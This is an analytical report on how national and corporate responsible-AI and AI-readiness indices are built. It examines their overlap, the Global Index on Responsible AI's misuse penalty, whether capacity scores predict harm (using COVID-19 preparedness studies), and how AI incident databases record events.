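Overlap gets worse when publishers put whole indices inside new ones. The older Oxford index used both the Global Cybersecurity Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The current edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI includes the Global Cybersecurity Index, so anyone who combines the two today counts the cybersecurity score twice.

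*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores democracy and AI governance by averaging up to seven parts. Five are other organisations' indices, including the Oxford ranking and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The other two are the status of a country's AI regulator, with full marks for founding a safety institute, and the status of its AI legislation. Every part therefore measures institutions, laws or reputation, and several already reflect other organisations' weightings.

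### Do all the indices measure one thing?

The AI Preparedness Index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Levy Yeyati found that its scores correlate at 0.93 with those of the older Oxford index, although Oxford Insights asks whether governments can use AI and the IMF asks whether economies can adapt to it. The two indices' infrastructure scores correlate at 0.92, their governance scores at 0.85 and their innovation scores at 0.75. An index that includes both, as the index for middle powers does, gives nearly double weight to whatever they have in common.

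Most of the other correlations between national AI indices are too weak to suggest that they all measure how rich and well run a country is. Levy Yeyati first compared five indices: Oxford, the IMF, Tortoise Media's index of AI capacity, Stanford University's index of AI "vibrancy" and the OECD's Going Digital data. Their average correlation was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33.

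The Tortoise and OECD indices, for example, are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's index correlate at −0.44, so among the countries that both cover, those with a more active AI sector tend to score lower on responsible AI.

There is also a more exact argument against a single underlying quantity. Suppose each index were a noisy measurement of the same thing, and the noise in one index were unrelated to the noise in the others. The correlation between two indices would then be the product of their correlations with that thing:

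corr(Oxford, IMF) = a × b = 0.93

Suppose a single underlying quantity explains the correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford and IMF indices, and they correlate with it at a and b. Then a × b = 0.93, and since neither a nor b can be larger than 1, both must be at least 0.93. If the AGILE Index correlates with the same quantity at c, its correlations with Oxford and the IMF should be a × c and b × c, which can differ by no more than about 8%. The actual correlations are 0.50 and 0.72, a difference of 44%, so one common quantity can't produce all three correlations.

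A weak point in this argument is that the 0.93 correlation comes from a much larger group of countries than the 40 in the AGILE Index. The Oxford and IMF scores may be less correlated within those 40. That correlation would have to be below about 0.7 for a single quantity to fit the data.

The links with income vary a good deal as well. Levy Yeyati correlated the innovation part of six indices with GDP per head, and calculated how much of the variation in all seven overall scores can be explained by GDP per head together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean:

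| Index | Innovation score and GDP per head (correlation) | Overall score explained by income and region |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.01 | 3% |
| Tortoise | 0.37 | 18% |
| OECD Going Digital | 0.22 | 23% |
| AGILE | 0.70 | 33% |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | not calculated | 36% |
| Oxford Insights | 0.59 | 39% |
| IMF | 0.70 | 43% |

Levy Yeyati describes most of the correlations with income as rather weak. That description fits the Stanford index but understates the correlation for the IMF index, where income explains 43% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Wealth clearly matters for most of these indices, but it doesn't explain enough of the differences in scores to support the claim that they all measure wealth.

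Several things could make the indices look less alike than they are. Stanford's index covers 36 countries and the Oxford index 183. Correlations tend to shrink when a group contains only countries with sizeable AI sectors, because those countries differ less from one another. The editions also date from different years. Some of the paper's sample sizes are clearly wrong (one note mentions 306 countries outside Latin America and the Caribbean), so the second decimal place of its correlations is not very reliable.

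The Oxford figures are also out of date. Levy Yeyati used the 2023 edition, in which China ranked 23rd. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that China came sixth in the 2025 edition, under the new six-pillar method. Part of this rise may reflect real changes over two years, but now that a major AI power has moved 17 places, the Oxford index may no longer agree so closely with the IMF's.

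China's rank depends heavily on the index. It is first in AGILE, second in Tortoise and Stanford, 29th in the IMF's index and 32nd in the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. The United States is in the top five in nearly all of them. Scores differ even on narrower subjects such as innovation, where six indices have an average correlation of only 0.58.

Circularity is therefore a problem of particular indices and comparisons. Using the Oxford index to "confirm" the IMF's tells us very little, whereas agreement between Tortoise and the OECD would be more informative. But low agreement with other indices doesn't make an index a good measure of risk. Tortoise and Stanford largely measure the strength of a country's AI industry and research, which is closer to hazard than to safety.

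### Assessing risk and readiness separately

Some of the people behind the two Chinese indices have since taken a different approach in a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which appeared in November, assesses the risks of frontier AI in one chapter and the readiness of 24 countries in another, and never combines them into one score. Zeng Yi, the lead researcher on both indices, is one of three leaders of the programme behind the report.

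The risk chapter uses safety tests of models, incident records and expert judgment. It covers five areas: misuse and crime, false information, failures in critical systems, long-term social effects, and catastrophic or existential risks. For each area, the researchers separately describe how strong the evidence is and how severe the harm is. Misuse, for example, has many recorded incidents and has caused substantial harm. Catastrophic risks have little real-world evidence so far, but their possible consequences are severe.

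The readiness chapter has 130 detailed yes-or-no indicators, grouped into 22 broader ones. Each country gets a tier from S (the highest) to D on each of the 22. The researchers do not combine these tiers any further. They publish no overall country scores or ranking, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

The new rules also fix two weaknesses of the earlier indices. A law counts only if it specifically addresses AI or explicitly mentions AI systems, so general cybersecurity laws no longer earn credit. For indicators about implementation, adopting a rule is no longer enough, and the researchers require a record of an event since January 2024, such as a penalty, an inspection or an emergency exercise.

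Scoring the subjects separately shows where readiness and risk don't match. About two thirds of the 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements (tier S or A) for setting AI standards, but only about a quarter have them for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling how risky systems are deployed. Yet the World Internet Conference finds that misuse, false information and critical system failures are already doing damage, and these call for fast reporting and response. An average would have partly hidden the poor marks for incident reporting behind the good marks for standards.

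High-income countries are more ready overall than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones are similarly ready overall, though this comparison is fragile because there are so few poorer countries. The researchers also point out that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks one, which matters most where official websites are hard to search.

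A drawback of this separation is that the risk assessment is global and has no results for individual countries, so nobody can use it to check whether readier countries suffer less harm. Researchers would need a measure of harm for each country from another source, most naturally a count of incidents.

That comparison would bring back slight coupling, because incidents help countries reach the higher tiers. To get an S or an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official record of having received, handled or reported a specific AI incident. For an S or an A in deployment control, an authority must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. One detailed indicator also uses the OECD monitor and two other incident databases to check whether governments responded to recorded cases.

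These are reasonable ways to test whether a reporting system works, but a country with no incidents can't get top marks for incident reporting, however well it has prepared. If readiness scores rose with the number of incidents, part of the reason would be that top marks require incidents, so the researcher would have to remove these indicators before comparing the two.

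## How much does documented harm count in a responsible-AI scorecard?

Unlike in most national scorecards, a government can lose points in the Global Index on Responsible AI for its own misuse of AI. The index covers 135 countries, and its deduction for misuse is never more than 10%, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Countries earn points for laws, government programmes, the work of campaigners and general national conditions.

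### How a country earns its points

The index covers five equally weighted subjects, which its publishers call dimensions: trust and safety, AI use in public service, labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, and ethics and sustainability. For each subject, it uses three kinds of evidence, or pillars: government policy (60% of the score), engagement by civil society organisations (10%) and enabling conditions (30%).

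The policy pillar has 17 topics, such as children's rights, AI literacy and public procurement. On each topic, researchers in the country look for up to two policy documents and score them mainly by type. A binding law gets 12 points, a non-binding strategy 10, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. A document can earn up to four more points for applying across sectors, for public consultation, for provisions on implementation and for covering the topic thoroughly. The government also gets 2 points for each programme or project on the topic, up to 6 points. The maximum for each topic is therefore 16 + 6 = 22.

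A law that nobody has acted on can therefore earn 16 of the 22 points, or 73%. Where a country had an active policy on a topic, Adeleke and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. All kinds of programme earn the same points, so a training workshop counts as much as an independent oversight body. Implementation included training courses and workshops in 70 countries, and independent oversight bodies in 28.

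The enabling conditions are the 15 outside measures, some of which other national indices also use. They cover cybersecurity, the rule of law, digital public services, democracy, labour rights, the affordability of phones and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. None is specifically about AI. There is a reason to include some of them, since working courts make an AI law easier to enforce. But Kosovo scores zero for AI policy and still gets 18.6 points overall, 18.3 of them from enabling conditions.

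### What the penalty takes away

The researchers also looked for governments that had used AI in ways that count in the index as an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy. The seven categories are biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons or armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. Researchers could record only one case per category, so the penalty depends on how many kinds of misuse they found. Face recognition would count once whether a government used it in one railway station or in every city.

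| Kinds of misuse | Score multiplied by | A score of 70 becomes | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 70.0 | 100 |
| One | 0.96 | 67.2 | 23 |
| Two | 0.93 | 65.1 | 8 |
| Three | 0.91 | 63.7 | 2 (Belarus, Israel) |
| Four or more | 0.90 | 63.0 | 2 (China, Netherlands) |

The publishers give the total of 35 countries. Dividing each country's final score by the weighted average of its pillar scores gives the breakdown. Each further kind of misuse lowers a country's score by less than the one before, and a fifth would not lower it at all.

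Policy points are worth a good deal by comparison. Full marks on one policy topic add 4 points to the overall score in the three subjects that have three topics, and 3 points in the two that have four. These are the possible gains before any penalty, for a country that previously had nothing on the topic:

| Change | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|
| One new government programme on one topic | +0.3 to +0.4 |
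| A non-binding strategy on one topic | +1.4 to +2.5 |
| A binding law on one topic | +1.6 to +2.9 |
| Binding rules on the ten topics that EU regulations cover | +18 to +24 |
| First kind of misuse, at a score of 70 | −2.8 |
| Four or more kinds of misuse, at a score of 70 | −7.0 |

(The gains assume that the rules apply to both government and business. An exemption for defence and security would reduce them by a tenth.)

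A country that scores 70 before a deduction for one kind of misuse could get back to 70 by passing a very good law on one new topic, since (70 + 2.9) × 0.96 = 70.0. Full marks on two new topics would offset four kinds of misuse, since (70 + 8) × 0.90 = 70.2. A single broad law can add many more points. Peru, for example, has a decree that covers 13 of the 17 topics. Moving from the lowest low-carbon electricity share in the index to the highest adds 3 points, which is also enough to outweigh the first kind of misuse.

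Adeleke and colleagues write that the penalty ensures that governance failures "are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere". A country with recorded misuse does always score lower than an otherwise identical country without it, but it can still regain the lost points elsewhere while the misuse continues.

The penalty affects the ranking where scores are close together. The Netherlands falls from 77.2 to 69.5, and from first place to fifth. Without any penalties, Norway would be third, behind the Netherlands and France, instead of first. China falls from 48.4 to 43.6, and would rank 35th instead of 42nd if only its own penalty were removed.

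The publishers apply the penalty to the overall score, not to the scores for the five subjects. The Netherlands has the highest trust and safety score of the 135 countries, 83.7. France has the highest score for AI use in public service, 78.1, although researchers recorded two kinds of misuse by its government.

Multiplying also means governments with low scores lose the fewest points. Belarus loses 1.5 points for three kinds of misuse, while Portugal loses 2.5 for one. Myanmar loses half a point.

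For the penalty, researchers recorded whether a government had deployed a system in one of the seven categories. They did not assess what the system did to people, so the penalty doesn't measure harm itself. Harm by private companies doesn't count, so a country's score would stay the same if its companies' chatbots or hiring software began to hurt far more people.

The publishers acknowledge most of these limits. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index doesn't measure the effects of AI or of the rules for it. They also concede that the penalty may not capture the scale or severity of misuse, and that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

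### What the statistical audit found

A statistical audit annexed to the methodology compares the published ranking with 47 versions that use different scales, weights and ways of averaging. According to the audit, the index is reliable and statistically coherent. The top and bottom of the ranking were stable, but about a third of countries moved by more than ten places even in the versions most like the published one.

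Geometric averages, which penalise uneven scores, changed the ranking most. The published ranges for each country's rank exclude the versions that use them. When the auditors dropped one indicator at a time, removing the share of low-carbon electricity changed the ranking most.

None of the versions listed in the annex changes the size of the penalty, so the audit gives no evidence that 10% is a better maximum than 5% or 30%. The choice matters for some countries. With a maximum of 30%, the Netherlands would score 54 and rank about 26th if every other score stayed the same.

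### Should the penalty be larger?

The main reason to keep the penalty small is that open countries reveal more of their own misuse. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their scores are consistent with it. Of the 35 countries with recorded misuse, 19 are in the top third of the ranking, 11 in the middle third and 5 in the bottom third. The five countries with the highest scores for civil society engagement (Ukraine, Israel, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom) all have recorded misuse.

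The Netherlands is the most awkward case. It has a public register of government algorithms, which the publishers praise as one of three notable examples of disclosure, but it also has the maximum penalty. Tripling that penalty would push the country far down the ranking, while a government that kept similar systems secret would lose no points.

There are other possible explanations for the pattern. Governments at the bottom of the ranking may use less AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, cautions that low scores in the ranking's first edition often reflect an earlier stage of AI deployment or limited institutional capacity. Campaigners may also become more active because their government misuses AI. Misuse could then slightly raise a country's score, since the civil society pillar gives credit for lawsuits, monitoring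 and public campaigns.

However, the index already rewards openness, with up to 4 points for disclosing the government's algorithms, 2 for public access to information and 2 for an active civil society that holds the state to account. These 8 points are slightly more than the 7.7 that the Netherlands loses. Governments also tend to publicise their AI policies and keep quiet about misuse, so gaps in the evidence will usually make a country look better than it is. A small penalty for misuse adds to this error. Secrecy also doesn't always hide misuse, since researchers found three kinds in Belarus and four in China.

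The evidence is probably too crude to support a much larger multiplier. A brief local trial and years of nationwide surveillance can count the same when only categories are counted, and a 30% deduction would give that count a lot of influence. This is a reason to show misuse separately, so that readers can judge it for themselves. The publishers' database has the number of recorded cases for each country, but their main table of scores leaves it out.

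### What company surveys count as maturity

Surveys of responsible-AI "maturity" score companies roughly as the policy pillar scores countries, but without any penalty. The figures in the AI Index come from a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the latest round covered about 500 organisations, and respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Many were therefore grading programmes they run or pay for. The survey has no responses from China.

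McKinsey rates each company on a four-level scale based on what it has set up, so a company can reach the highest level whether or not its AI systems harm fewer people. At level 1 a company has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 its comprehensive programme is fully operational. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the latest round added a fifth area, controls on AI agents. Asia-Pacific had the highest regional average, at 2.5, and North America and Latin America had the lowest, at 2.2.

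Organisations that spend more on responsible AI and make someone clearly accountable for it tend to score higher. McKinsey reports significantly higher maturity among those that invest at least $25 million. This favours large companies. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of companies with revenue of $30 billion or more expected to spend that much, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Organisations that put a dedicated AI governance role or an internal audit and ethics team in charge score 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody is clearly accountable.

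Both findings are partly circular. Governance is one of the five areas in the maturity score, so appointing someone to take charge probably raises the score directly. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers the previous round, includes hiring specialists and buying systems to comply with responsible-AI practices among the investments. The maturity score measures those same practices, so a correlation between spending and maturity may show only that companies acquired the staff and systems they paid for.

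The survey asked about incidents, using the OECD's definition, which covers injuries, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to property, communities or the environment. In both years, 8% of organisations reported at least one. But neither Stanford HAI nor McKinsey reports whether companies with higher maturity had fewer incidents.

The sample may be too small to answer that question. Eight percent of 500 is 40 companies. Suppose 15 of them were in the more mature half of the sample and 25 in the less mature half. The incident rates would be 6% and 10%, and even a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The drop in companies rating their response to incidents as excellent, from 28% to 18%, has the same problem, because 18% of 40 is about seven companies.

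The survey's closest thing to a comparison is a question about what responsible-AI policies had achieved. A quarter of respondents credited the policies with a decrease in incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Respondents often have a stake in the policies, and three times as many organisations reported a decrease as reported any incident at all. Both answers could be true, since a company may have had incidents in earlier years or may be comparing itself with what it expected. But the survey has no comparison group to show whether the policies caused any decrease.

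Another survey found incidents to be far more common. In *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, the IT services company Infosys reports that 95% of the companies it surveyed had experienced AI-related incidents in the past two years, and that only 2% met its standard for responsible AI. These incidents include regulatory noncompliance, privacy violations and security breaches. Different samples, periods and definitions could all contribute to the gap between 8% and 95%. The gap is so wide that a company's incident record may depend more on who conducts the survey than on how mature the company's programme is.

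## Does a high capacity score predict fewer harms?

A score that counts only laws, staff and policies can still help people judge risk if it is a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it helps to forecast. For example, a council knows in May how many lifeguards it has hired, but not how many people will drown in August. If well-staffed beaches have had fewer drownings in past summers than expected given their currents and crowds, the council can use the number of lifeguards to help forecast drownings.

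### The case for counting capacity

Safeguards depend on people and institutions that can test an AI model, notice when it causes harm and have the authority to withdraw it. A government that employs nobody to do this will probably respond badly to harm, and a capacity score can reveal that gap before any harm occurs.

Outcomes take longer to observe than capacity, and the worst ones may come too late to learn from. Suppose one country has a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance. The chance of going ten years without one is about 90% for the first country (0.99¹⁰) and 60% for the second. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that a country has the lower risk, and waiting for stronger evidence means risking a catastrophe.

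Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer defend pandemic preparedness scores in a similar way in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (2023). They argue that these scores are meant to find gaps in capacities that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a good response. Governments can hold one another to account for filling such gaps, but not for having good leaders or trusting citizens.

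This is a good defence of capacity scores as checklists. But reading a high score as low risk is a forecast, which needs testing against outcomes that did not go into the score. Stoto and colleagues give an example of such a test from hospitals, where closely following infection-control rules should go with fewer deaths after surgery.

Calling a capacity "necessary" is also a claim about outcomes, since places without it shouldn't do well. Researchers can't test a score against catastrophes that haven't happened, but they can test it against smaller harms. The score's defenders would then have to argue that the capacities that prevent small harms also prevent large ones.

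### A forecast made just before a pandemic

The closest large test comes from public health. In October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to deal with infectious disease outbreaks, using 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and government effectiveness.

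The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). The average was about 40. The publishers set these scores before the pandemic, so its death toll could not have influenced them.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index's scores with pandemic results in 36 OECD countries as of 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, the share of patients who had recovered, and tests per thousand people, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. New Zealand, 35th in the world for preparedness, came first. Countries with a better preparedness rank tended to have a worse pandemic rank (correlation −0.41, p = 0.013).

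Two of the four measures are questionable. One is testing, which is itself a capacity. The other is the recovery rate, which ranges from 0.35% in the Netherlands to an impossible 124% in New Zealand, so it probably reflects record-keeping more than medical care. But these faults don't explain the result, because ranking the same countries on deaths alone gives a correlation of −0.40.

Other researchers also found no sign of protection. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, concluded that neither the index nor a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO) correlated with how fast countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. When Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, they found 12 studies of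 mortality. Seven linked higher scores to higher mortality, three found no significant link, and three linked higher scores to lower mortality. (One study counts twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.)

### Why the sign changed

The early comparisons had at least three problems. The first wave didn't reach every country at the same time, countries with good laboratories and registries counted a larger share of their deaths, and countries with high scores tended to have more older people, who were much more likely to die of the disease.

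Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, shows that the index's correlation with COVID-19 deaths per head depended heavily on the date. In the larger countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom, the correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The preparedness scores were the same throughout, and the age structure of these countries can hardly have changed in a year.

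Counting deaths is a case of capacity leaking into the outcome measure:

reported deaths = true deaths × share counted

A better health system counts a larger share of deaths, so it can report more deaths even when fewer people die. This is mathematical coupling again, but here it makes capacity look harmful, whereas an AI risk score that subtracts capacity makes it look protective. Worldwide, countries had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts the true toll at 18.2 million. That figure is an estimate of excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level.

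Differences in age and in how countries count deaths can hide a protective effect, as in this example of two invented countries. In the reference population, COVID-19 kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 people 65 or older.

| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths per 100,000 | 180 | 150 |
| Share counted | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 162 | 30 |
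| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Expected deaths per 100,000, given age | 240 | 88 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.70 |

The high-scoring country's reported death rate was more than five times the other country's. Counting all deaths cuts the difference to a fifth, and after adjusting for age, the high-scoring country's death rate was less than half the other's.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made these adjustments for 183 countries. They took estimates of excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre, and divided each country's figure by the deaths it would have had at American death rates for each age group:

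mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at age i × number of people of age i)

This is the last row of the table, with the United States as the reference. The index's correlation with excess mortality was weakly positive (0.11) before the age adjustment and negative (−0.39) after it. After also adjusting for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79, so a country with 10 more points would be expected to have a ratio lower by roughly a quarter of that average.

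The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic and is therefore a poor test of forecasting. But the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. (These figures are from the original paper of July 2023. The journal published a *Correction* (2023) that November.)

The result for infections changes in a similar way. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries 100 days after each one's first case. The index had no clear relationship with reported cases, but a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer estimated infections, which include unreported ones.

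### How firm is the protective result?

The result depends heavily on whose death estimates the researchers use. Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*:

| Source of excess mortality | Change in mortality ratio per 5 index points, adjusted for income | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
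| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The protective relationship disappears when either the WHO's or *The Economist*'s estimates are used instead. The estimates differ most where data are worst. In countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, which are far too low in many poor countries.

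However, *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023) describes five letters criticizing IHME's figures, one of them co-written by Ariel Karlinsky, who helped compile a widely used dataset of deaths from all causes.

The outcome measure may also be partly circular. For almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, IHME's figure comes from a statistical model that predicts excess deaths from other facts about the country. If those facts include measures of wealth or health care, which are also related to the preparedness score, the model will build in part of the correlation that researchers later find. The WHO and *The Economist* also fill gaps with models, so using their estimates instead doesn't remove the problem.

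Several of the paper's authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers. Their affiliation doesn't make the result wrong, and they reported unfavorable analyses, but a result this sensitive needs confirmation from people with no stake in the index.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful association between the index and either infections per head or deaths per infection. The study covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and used IHME data that corrected for under-reporting. It adjusted both rates for income and other background conditions, and deaths per infection for age as well. Trust was a better predictor. If the relationship were causal, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40% of infections.

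So correcting for age and under-reporting doesn't guarantee that a study will find a protective effect. The two studies also measure different outcomes and adjust for different background conditions, and either difference could affect the results.

Researchers can avoid relying on modelled deaths by studying only countries that count deaths well. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. For each country, they projected the number of deaths expected without a pandemic and calculated the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded it. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had significantly lower excess mortality.

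Jang and colleagues then separated advanced economies from emerging ones, and found that the relationship weakened within each group and was no longer significant in most years. The advanced economies had higher scores, 57.9 on average against 47.4, and fewer excess deaths, so much of the overall correlation came from the gap between the two groups. The researchers conclude that the index may work better as a marker of a country's general institutional and economic strength than as a predictor among similar countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the weaker results don't prove that preparedness has no effect.

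Comparisons within one country avoid some of these differences. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two preparedness indices on the American states and the District of Columbia over three periods of 2020. In the first period, higher scores on both indices were associated with more reported deaths. In the second, a higher score on one index was associated with lower excess mortality. No other relationship was significant.

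The best evidence in favour of preparedness may come from a study with a different design, *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) followed 191 countries over time and used difference-in-differences, which compares how much outcomes changed in one group with how much they changed in another. This cancels out fixed differences between countries, such as geography. They report that progress on health security made health systems more resilient during the pandemic, although a resilient health system isn't the same outcome as fewer deaths.

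### Which part of the score was doing the predicting?

A composite indicator can predict well because of a single component. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the whole index correlated with the mortality ratio at −0.39, but the risk environment category alone correlated at −0.59. Government effectiveness, one measure within that category, correlated at −0.60. The health system category correlated at only −0.29, and its relationship with mortality was no longer significant after adjusting for income and for the large number of tests. The risk environment was also the only category still associated with lower mortality when the death estimates came from the WHO and *The Economist*.

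This helps to explain the American result. In the 2019 edition, the United States ranked first in four of the six categories but 19th for its risk environment. Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, 40 had a lower mortality ratio than the United States.

Stoto and colleagues take the strength of this category as a sign that the index measures resilience well, because the index covers social and political conditions as well as preparedness. That is a fair reading of the index as a whole, but the result is weaker evidence that laboratories, emergency plans and trained staff saved lives, since a measure of competent government could have produced much of the same forecast without counting them.

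Several national AI indices include World Bank governance indicators, which could predict AI harms on their own. If one of these indices turned out to predict harms, its publisher would still have to show that counting AI institutes and AI laws improved the prediction. Otherwise, a government could set up the institutes and pass the laws that the index counts and gain very little.

### Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct

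ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, have a longer record than AI safety scorecards. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic et al., 2019) found a size bias in ASSET4, a large ESG database, with larger companies getting better scores. Refinitiv, the database's successor, claimed to have minimised the problem. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* repeats the analysis on the new data, controlling for other company characteristics, and still finds the bias.

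A large company might behave better. It can also afford a sustainability department to write policies, collect figures and answer raters' questions, which would raise its score even if its factories polluted as much as before. SaferAI had the same worry about AI companies when it stopped counting model cards and published research in its ratings.

*The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (Gregory, 2024) found that larger companies scored higher at every rating agency, but by different amounts. For many combinations of agency and industry, size and score were not significantly related. Part of the apparent advantage of size may therefore come from the industries that large companies work in, much as part of the advantage of preparedness came from national wealth.

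A correlation between ratings and company size can be a reason to doubt the ratings, but it doesn't show whether they work. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the ratings with records that neither the company nor the rater controls, such as fines for pollution or violations of labour law. If highly rated companies broke the law as often as similar companies with low ratings, the ratings would be measuring companies' paperwork rather than their conduct.

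### What carries over to AI

Neither McKinsey's maturity survey nor SaferAI's study of safety frameworks shows whether higher scores are associated with less harm, and a quick test could easily repeat the mistake made in 2020 with COVID-19. Countries with AI safety institutes tend to have more AI in use and more journalists and officials who record incidents. They may well have more recorded incidents per head, which a critic could take as proof that the institutes are useless. Adjusting for AI use and reporting might reverse the sign of the correlation, as it did in some of the COVID-19 studies, and comparing only rich countries might then make the correlation disappear. A single correlation in either direction would therefore be poor evidence.

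The pandemic test also differs from the AI case in how capacity affects the hazard. COVID-19 reached almost every country from outside, and better hospitals didn't make the virus more dangerous. AI capacity can add to the hazard, so even firm proof that health capacity saved lives would not justify counting AI capacity as protection.

Harm from AI crosses borders, so researchers would also have to choose whether to measure the harm that occurs in a country or the harm that its companies cause. A capacity score could predict one but not the other.

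Epidemiologists could also work around bad reporting, because many countries register all deaths whatever the cause, and researchers can subtract a normal year's deaths from that total. No similar total exists for AI harms, and incident databases have faults.

Company ratings cover too few companies to test this well. The AI Safety Index grades nine, so a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.67 to pass an ordinary significance test. Researchers would usually miss a correlation as strong as the one between preparedness and COVID-19 mortality (−0.39), and would need about 50 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

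## Can incident counts serve as the independent measure?

Testing whether high-scoring countries and companies cause less harm requires a record of the harm. The two best-known public records are the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD runs, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Both depend partly on a country's capacity, even though they list events instead of policies. An event enters them only after somebody has noticed it, made it public and filed it. That takes journalists, investigators and officials, and some countries have far more of them than others.

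### How an event becomes a record

AIM is almost fully automatic. It starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. One language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then check each article, and the group gets the most common label. Another model reads the top three articles and writes a title, a summary, the type of harm and the country. Finally, the software looks up the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with one of them.

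Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to AIID, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count too, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near miss when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors also name the people harmed and the alleged developer and deployer. They write "alleged" because AIID doesn't judge whether the claims are true.

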